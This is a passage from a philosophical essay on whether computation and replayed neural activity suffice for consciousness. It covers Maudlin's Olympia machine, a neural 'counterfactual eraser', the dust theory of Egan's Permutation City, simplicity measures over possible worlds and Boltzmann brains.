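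### Maudlin's idle machinery

Maudlin accepts the functionalist's answer to Zuboff but argues that it creates problems. He imagines a machine called Klara running a program that is supposed to produce a toothache when given a particular input. Klara's memory is a row of water troughs, where a full trough stands for 1 and an empty one for 0. Maudlin rearranges the troughs in the order Klara visits them on this run, and joins two troughs with a pipe wherever Klara returns to the same location.

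A second machine, Olympia, starts out as a mechanical arm that moves along the row, filling and emptying troughs just as Klara would have. The arm makes the same movements whatever the troughs contain. Anyone who thinks a toothache requires complex computation should deny that the arm has a toothache.

Maudlin then gives Olympia the missing alternatives. He puts a float in each trough and chains it to a block. The block jams the gears of a complete copy of Klara, stopped at the corresponding point in the run. If the arm comes to a trough with unexpected contents, the float moves, the chain pulls out the block, and that copy of Klara takes over. Olympia would now respond correctly to any input, so by the functionalist's standard it runs the program. But when it gets the original input, no float moves and every copy of Klara stands still.

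The functionalist has to say that Olympia has a toothache only when the copies are attached, although the same physical activity takes place either way. On this view, smaller changes would also stop the toothache. A thin piece of metal hanging between the gears of each copy, touching nothing, would prevent it because the metal would jam the gears if the block ever came out. If the chains slowly rusted, the toothaches would stop once the chains became too weak to pull out the blocks, even though nothing had pulled on them. Maudlin compares these changes to removing pins that a pinball never reaches, which does not change the ball's path.

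The argument assumes that an experience depends only on the physical activity at the time. Maudlin thinks this is much more plausible for a toothache, which is complete while it happens, than for intelligence, which depends partly on what someone could do. Some functionalists have tried to keep the assumption. Hardcastle, in *Conscious Computations*, says that Maudlin misunderstands the difference between an algorithm and the actual computations. Klein, in *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem*, proposes defining implementation in terms of dispositions, tendencies such as the fragility of a glass that nobody has dropped.

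Another reply to Maudlin is that Olympia may not be running the right program. Maudlin counts Olympia as being in a given state if either a copy of Klara is running in that state or the arm is passing a certain trough. Kanai and Ma require a system's states to be real divisions within it that affect how it behaves, and Maudlin's either-or definition looks more like a label he has attached. A functionalist who follows Chalmers can add that the moving arm has nothing like the many interacting parts of a brain.

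Even if Maudlin is right, a computer could still be conscious. He allows that a brain made of silicon or water pipes might be conscious, as long as its parts really act on one another. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, likewise separate objections to computational functionalism from objections to the possibility of digital consciousness, since someone could reject the theory and still think suitable hardware would support a mind.

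### A clamp that injects no current

The objections to Olympia have less force if the original neurons still produce all the activity and only the unused alternatives are removed. *Does neural computation feel like something?* describes such a case. Its five simulated neurons form a ring, and each receives signals from the three before it. Two input nodes, which stand for the relay between the eye and the visual cortex, feed two of the neurons, *a* and *b*. Green light turns on both nodes, and all five neurons fire. Red light turns on only one node, so *b* fires and the others stay silent. The argument doesn't depend on so small a network being conscious, and the researchers invite readers to substitute whatever computation they think consciousness requires.

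There are two ways to replay the green recording. A feedforward replay overwrites the neurons' voltages regardless of what they are doing. A feedback replay uses a voltage clamp, which only corrects departures from the recording. In the dark, the clamp supplies the current that the input nodes would have supplied. Under red light, it supplies no current to *b*, which already has its input, and supplies what *a* is missing, so all five neurons fire as they did for green.

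If the light is green, every neuron matches the recording, so the clamp injects no current and the neurons drive one another just as they did the first time. But while the clamp is on, the network cannot respond to red, because the clamp would correct it back to green. The researchers call the device a "counterfactual eraser" and distinguish leaving it on with nothing to correct from switching it off. A functionalist who requires alternatives must say that this difference can affect experience, while someone who requires only actual causation can say that the participant sees green in both cases.

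The researchers compare the eraser to a thought experiment that Harry Frankfurt published in 1969. A man decides to commit an immoral act, and a device in his brain would force him to do it if he changed his mind. He doesn't change his mind, so the device never activates. Frankfurt concluded that the man is responsible even though he could not have done otherwise. If an idle device can reduce consciousness, a functionalist may have to say that the man acted voluntarily but with less consciousness than usual, or none.

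The functionalist's best reply is that a device ready to intervene is part of the system's organization. A car with a speed limiter set to 100 kilometres an hour drives normally at 80, but it can no longer go faster than 100. *Does neural computation feel like something?* largely concedes the point. When the researchers restate the case for a Turing machine, a simple abstract model of a computer, they count the idle clamp as part of the rules that determine the machine's next step. There is also some reason to think the change could matter to a person who sees green, because seeing green seems to involve telling it apart from other colours, and the clamped network responds the same way to all of them.

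This shows that the organization has changed, but not that the experience has. The speed limiter makes no difference to a drive at 80.

A functionalist might do better to treat the clamp as an outside threat to the mind. The participant's synapses keep their own dispositions, and she sees green as long as the clamp does not interfere with them. This fits Maudlin's suggestion, near the end of his paper, that the physical activity itself should support the counterfactuals. In the five-neuron network, the same connections that are active under green light would carry a different pattern under red. Olympia's alternatives depend on machinery that is not moving, and in a full replay the synapses no longer control the firing. So on this version of functionalism, Olympia and the full replay are not conscious, but the participant still has her experience under an idle clamp. Its defenders would still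 have to say where a mind ends, and how much current a clamp may inject before it controls the firing.

The perfectly idle clamp is also harder to achieve in living tissue than in a simulation. Neurons are noisy, so a second response to green light would never match the first exactly. The replay would have to inject current constantly to cancel the new noise and restore the old. A deterministic program has no such noise, so the case fits Durham's Copy better than it fits a person.

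### Where theories of consciousness stop the replay

Gidon and colleagues took their three steps, from replay through blocked synapses to scattered tissue, and asked where existing theories would say that the experience ends. They reached these verdicts:

| Theory | What consciousness depends on | Where the experience ends |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated information theory | The possible causes and effects within a network | At the replay |
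| Electromagnetic field theories | The brain's electromagnetic field | When surgery changes the brain's shape |
| Global workspace theory | Broadcasting information across the brain | Nowhere, without an added assumption |
| Higher-order theories | The brain's processing of its own mental states | Nowhere, without an added assumption |
| Recurrent processing theory | Feedback between areas of the cortex | Nowhere, without an added assumption |
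| Searle's biological naturalism | The causal powers of living tissue, which it does not specify | Unclear |

Integrated information theory gives the firmest answer. It calculates a quantity called Φ from all the transitions a system could make, so under the theory a brain can be conscious while every neuron is silent, provided the neurons could still affect one another. For the same reason, the 2025 paper concludes that an idle clamp would sharply reduce Φ. The researchers do not regard this as a formal challenge to the theory, which never tied consciousness to what a system is doing. But anyone who finds it absurd that an idle device could diminish an experience has the same reason to doubt both integrated information theory and functionalism.

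Field theories can explain why scattering a brain would matter, which most of the other theories cannot. But they also imply that the replayed brain is conscious, as long as the clamps leave the relevant field unchanged.

Gidon and colleagues' verdict on global workspace theory is less convincing. They reason that the replay could reproduce the activity pattern that accompanies broadcasting. But broadcasting information means making it available to other parts of the brain, and under the clamps no part responds to what another sends. They ask whether it would be ad hoc for a theory to add that neurons must affect one another. For a theory that defines consciousness by function, this addition seems to spell out what "function" already meant. They read functionalism this way themselves in a later paper, where they argue that the replay changes the computation.

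The theories also have different implications for medicine. The prediction that extra electrodes could eventually weaken a blind patient's vision would be hard to test. A perfect replay of the visual cortex would send the rest of the brain the same signals as normal sight, so the patient would presumably describe the same scene even if her experience had faded. If her reports did get worse, that might be because the implant was stimulating the cortex badly.

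The disagreement matters directly for animal research. Suppose neuroscientists record the brain of an animal in agony, then replay the recording in its brain to study the circuits involved. If consciousness requires causes among the neurons, the animal feels nothing during the replay, even as it writhes. If the firing is enough, the scientists are putting it through the agony again. The animal would behave the same way in both cases, so they would have to decide how to treat it without being able to check whether it was suffering. Gidon and colleagues add that the same questions apply to software, where there is almost no limit on recording and replaying every detail.

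## Whether an orderly world counts against the dust theory

The dust theory treats causality as nothing more than correlation, so a lack of causal links can't refute it on its own terms. Egan's objection is that our universe obeys far simpler and more uniform laws than it would need merely to contain observers with a lasting sense of their own existence. If every arrangement of the dust containing such observers were real, arrangements that surrounded them with chaos would be "billions of times" more numerous than lawful ones. We find uniform laws, so he concludes that the pure theory is probably false.

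An observer needs some order, since someone whose memories dissolved every second could hardly notice that the world was regular. But our thinking doesn't depend on much of the order we find. For example, once astronomers correct for a distant galaxy's motion, its hydrogen absorbs light at the same wavelengths as hydrogen in a laboratory, and we could still think coherently if the wavelengths differed.

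Smith (2000) made the argument before Egan did, in *Re: Permutation City*, a post to the Extropians mailing list. He reasoned that very few "dust worlds" would be consistent, yet his own world appeared to be, and concluded that the theory was unlikely but still possible.

Egan's point is that if the dust theory were true, nearly all observers would find themselves in a messier universe than ours. One could reply that the doubters see order because only people in an orderly world would find the theory doubtful, but that kind of reply would excuse almost any theory. Observers' own existence shouldn't surprise them, since they can't find themselves in a universe without observers, but they could easily find themselves in a messier one than ours.

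The end of the novel reflects this doubt. Durham's world, Elysium, contains another simulation, the Autoverse, which has a simple chemistry of its own. Intelligent creatures evolve there, and when they reject the idea that anyone created their world, Elysium starts to collapse. Under the pure theory nothing could end Elysium, because any arrangement that contains observers persists. Egan says he wanted to dramatize a dissatisfaction he has never managed to make precise, and to suggest that the Elysians had yet to understand some deeper principle at work.

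### Moravec's simplest worlds

Moravec holds that all possible worlds are equally real, so he also has to explain why we seem so firmly tied to simple physical laws. He answers that we exist in many universes but are most likely to find ourselves in the simplest ones, which need the fewest things to be "just so". He compares this with the way we come across the number 5 more often than 53783425456, which needs many more digits to fall into place. He explains the stability of the laws similarly, arguing that our consciousness continues most simply if they keep working as before, at least until we die.

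In a mailing-list post, *Alternate deductive route to the existence of all universes*, Moravec (1999) says we should expect to be in universes that need the least initial information to explain us. If he is right, someone who believes the dust theory should expect an orderly world.

### Why the weighting decides the matter

Egan and Moravec disagree about how much each possible world counts. To use invented figures, suppose that specifying an observer takes 100 bits and specifying the surroundings takes 200. Suppose also that a 40-bit law generates both the observer and one particular set of surroundings, while every other set is chaotic and has no description shorter than a full list of its contents.

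This observer has 2²⁰⁰ possible surroundings, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰, and only one of them is lawful. If every arrangement counts equally, the observer should expect chaos.

If each description gets a weight of 2 to the minus its length in bits, the lawful world's 40-bit description gets 2⁻⁴⁰. Each chaotic world takes 300 bits, 100 for the observer and 200 for the surroundings, so it gets 2⁻³⁰⁰. Together the chaotic worlds get about 2²⁰⁰ × 2⁻³⁰⁰ = 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The lawful world now outweighs them by a factor of 2⁶⁰, roughly a billion billion, so the observer should expect order.

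The size of the surroundings doesn't affect the second result, because each extra bit doubles the number of chaotic worlds and halves the weight of each. The result depends on whether the law is shorter than a description of the observer alone. If the law took 120 bits, chaotic worlds would have most of the weight even under Moravec's weighting. Moravec must therefore also assume that the laws of physics, together with whatever it takes to pick one person out of the universe they produce, are simpler than a description of that person's mind alone. That may well be true of human minds.

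### What in the dust could favour simple worlds?

Moravec's comparison with numbers doesn't justify the weighting. Someone who types digits at random will produce 5 more often than 53783425456 because 5 is shorter. But full descriptions of lawful and chaotic surroundings are equally long, and the typist would produce the first thousand digits of pi no more often than any other sequence of a thousand digits. If a computer ran whatever was typed as a program, those digits of pi would come up far more often, because a short program can print them. The weighting requires something that works like that computer, and the dust contains only random events.

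He also needs to choose a language in which to measure the length of the descriptions. Tegmark (2003), in *Parallel Universes*, considered weighting each mathematical structure by 2 to the minus its description length. Tegmark believes that all these structures exist physically. He warned that the length depends on how one translates structures into strings of bits, and that there may be no most natural way to do it. In the illustration, a language with a one-bit name for the observer would describe each chaotic world in 201 bits. The chaotic worlds would then have a total weight of about one half, far more than the orderly ones.

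The usual reply is that changing the programming language alters the length of any description by at most a fixed amount, which matters less as descriptions get longer. But the fixed amount can be large, and sixty bits would cancel the lawful world's advantage. Moravec also can't easily insist on one language, because his argument from interpretation treats every encoding as legitimate. Schmidhuber's *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000) faces less difficulty because it starts from computer programs, which have a natural ordering by complexity.

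Equal counting needs a justification too. When there are infinitely many arrangements, the proportion of lawful ones depends on the order in which they are listed. In the usual order, half of the whole numbers are even, but the list 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, 9, 11, 6 and so on also contains every whole number, and only a third of its entries are even. Egan's "billions of times" therefore presupposes a measure, a rule that assigns weights to possibilities. Tegmark (2007), in *The Mathematical Universe*, calls the choice of a measure an unsolved problem and connects it with the question of whether running a simulation makes its world exist any "more". He thinks it would be absurd if a universe's reality depended on whether a memory stick held a complete description of it.

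In *Does the simulation argument even need simulations?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, the commenter VincentYu says that Egan's objection is too weak because a defender can postulate a suitable measure, a rule for how much each arrangement counts. Physicists do this for the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a measurement happens in some branch of the universe. Another participant replies that Egan is right if all arrangements count equally and wrong if simpler ones count for more, and that only outside evidence could settle which is correct. Quantum physicists have such evidence because the Born rule, which gives the probability of each outcome, agrees with experiments, but nobody has comparable evidence for how to weight arrangements of dust.

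A defender could treat the order we see as the missing evidence and infer that simple worlds carry more weight. The theory would then fit our world, but it would no longer explain why the world is orderly. Someone in a chaotic world could save the theory just as easily by choosing a different weighting.

The physicist Markus Müller openly adds the weighting as a law of nature. In *Law without law*, Müller (2017) starts from the states of observers rather than a physical world, and argues that observers will find themselves in a simple, computable world. McQueen and Müller (2026) debate the latest version in *Realism about the external world*. Its law gives the chance that an observer in one state will next be in another. Müller defines these chances by imagining coin tosses fed into a universal computer, which need not exist. This makes continuations with short programs more probable, much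 as in the case of the typist. He proves that an observer's experiences will come to match those of a given computable world with a probability of at least 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length of the shortest program that simulates what happens to the observer there.

Müller's theory predicts an orderly world because he built a preference for simplicity into it. That preference is an extra assumption, but it gives a definite form to the "deeper principle" Egan suspected.

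The philosopher Kelvin McQueen asks what Müller's probabilities are probabilities of, and one could ask Moravec the same thing. All the possible next states exist, including one in which you read the next sentence and one in which you stop reading. If a self moves into only one of them, the versions of you in the others seem to lack a self. If there is no such self, it is unclear what has a 90% chance of going one way. Müller replies that "what will happen to me next?" is a basic question, and that physicists use quantum probabilities successfully without agreeing on what they mean. The comparison only partly supports him, because anyone can check quantum probabilities by repeating an experiment and counting the results, whereas Müller's law is supposed to cover cases such as the duplication of a person, where outsiders see every outcome happen.

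### Zuboff's self-undermining physiology

Zuboff raises a different problem, which doesn't depend on the number of chaotic worlds. The two men named Spoilar in his story realize that if scattered firings are enough, the neurons in ordinary heads already supply every possible experience. Zuboff then has them apply this to their own evidence:

1. People believe in neurons because of their experiences of brains, instruments and laboratories.
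2. If scattered firings are enough, those experiences could occur in a world with a bare minimum of firings and none of the brains or laboratories they seem to reveal.
3. Having the experiences is therefore no reason to believe in the brains and laboratories.
4. The neural theory of experience rested on discoveries about brains, so anyone who accepts it in this form loses their reason for accepting it.

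This doesn't prove that scattered firings produce no experience. If you drew a sheet of paper from a box and read on it that a machine had printed every sheet in the box at random, the sentence might be true, but you couldn't learn that from the sheet. Likewise, the neural theory might be true even if nobody could have good evidence for it.

In the story, restoring some of Cassander's conditions, such as causal connection, would save physiology by making experiences harder to produce. Wanting our beliefs to be justified is not evidence that those conditions hold. But the scientists never argued for their assumption that only the neural firings matter, and giving up that assumption is more reasonable than giving up all of physiology.

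The dust theory has the same weakness, because Durham reaches it through brain scans and computers. Moravec acknowledges that his reasoning starts from physical science and ends by giving physical existence a "derivative role". His preference for simple worlds would protect him from this objection. If most orderly experiences belong to orderly worlds, then memories of laboratories are mostly accurate. The preference would answer both Zuboff and Egan, and without it Moravec has no good answer to either.

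### Boltzmann brains and the appeal to observation

Cosmologists have a similar problem with ordinary matter. In a universe that lasts long enough and keeps fluctuating at random, particles will occasionally form a working brain with false memories. These Boltzmann brains could eventually far outnumber observers who evolved on planets.

The standard argument against a randomly fluctuating universe is that I would probably be a Boltzmann brain in it, and I am not one. Carroll (2017), in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad*, thinks this is not quite right. He imagines a scientist who points to their arms and legs, and to the background radiation left over from the Big Bang, as evidence that they are not a Boltzmann brain. A colleague answers that in such a universe, most observers with exactly that evidence arose by chance. The scientist waits a moment, looks again and finds the radiation still there,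 but most observers who remember doing this would also have arisen by chance. Durham's Copy had the same difficulty, since he would remember ten smooth seconds however the computer had produced them.

Carroll concludes that no observation can rule out such a universe. He rejects it as "cognitively unstable" because anyone who believes in it must also believe that the knowledge of physics that led them to it probably arose in their head by random fluctuation. He recommends giving such theories a probability of zero, or close to it, before considering any evidence, though he admits that they could be true. His argument resembles Zuboff's and has the same limit.

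If all arrangements count equally, observers with false memories of an orderly world probably far outnumber those who have lived in one. This is awkward for Egan, because he then can't take the history of physics as given and can rely only on his experience seeming orderly now.

Page (2017) argues in *Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay* that ordinary probability can count against Boltzmann brains without Carroll's extra principle. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there are a thousand possible orderly observations and a billion disorderly ones. If a theory has only ordinary observers, who make only the orderly observations and make them equally often, each orderly observation has a probability of one in a thousand. If Boltzmann brains dominate and make every observation equally often, each has a probability of about one in a billion. A single orderly observation therefore favours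 the first theory by a factor of about a million, even if every memory in it is false.

Egan could use the same reasoning against the dust, but only if he is entitled to treat his experience as a random draw from all the experiences that would exist under the theory. Carroll describes an objection to this by the physicists James Hartle and Mark Srednicki. Suppose there is an even chance that a trillion intelligent creatures live on Jupiter. If I treat myself as a random draw from the solar system's thinkers, my being human makes it more than 99% likely that Jupiter has no such creatures, even though nobody has looked there. Someone who rejects this reasoning will ask only whether an experience like theirs exists somewhere. Under the dust theory every experience exists, so for them an orderly one is no evidence against the theory.

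Such a person could still follow Carroll and dismiss the dust theory as unstable. That objection works better against Boltzmann brains, because the case for them comes from physics and fails if the physics can't be trusted. A Platonist who accepts the dust theory on mathematical grounds relies less on experiments. But they still have to trust their memory of the argument, and if all arrangements count equally, most people who seem to remember following a sound argument never did.
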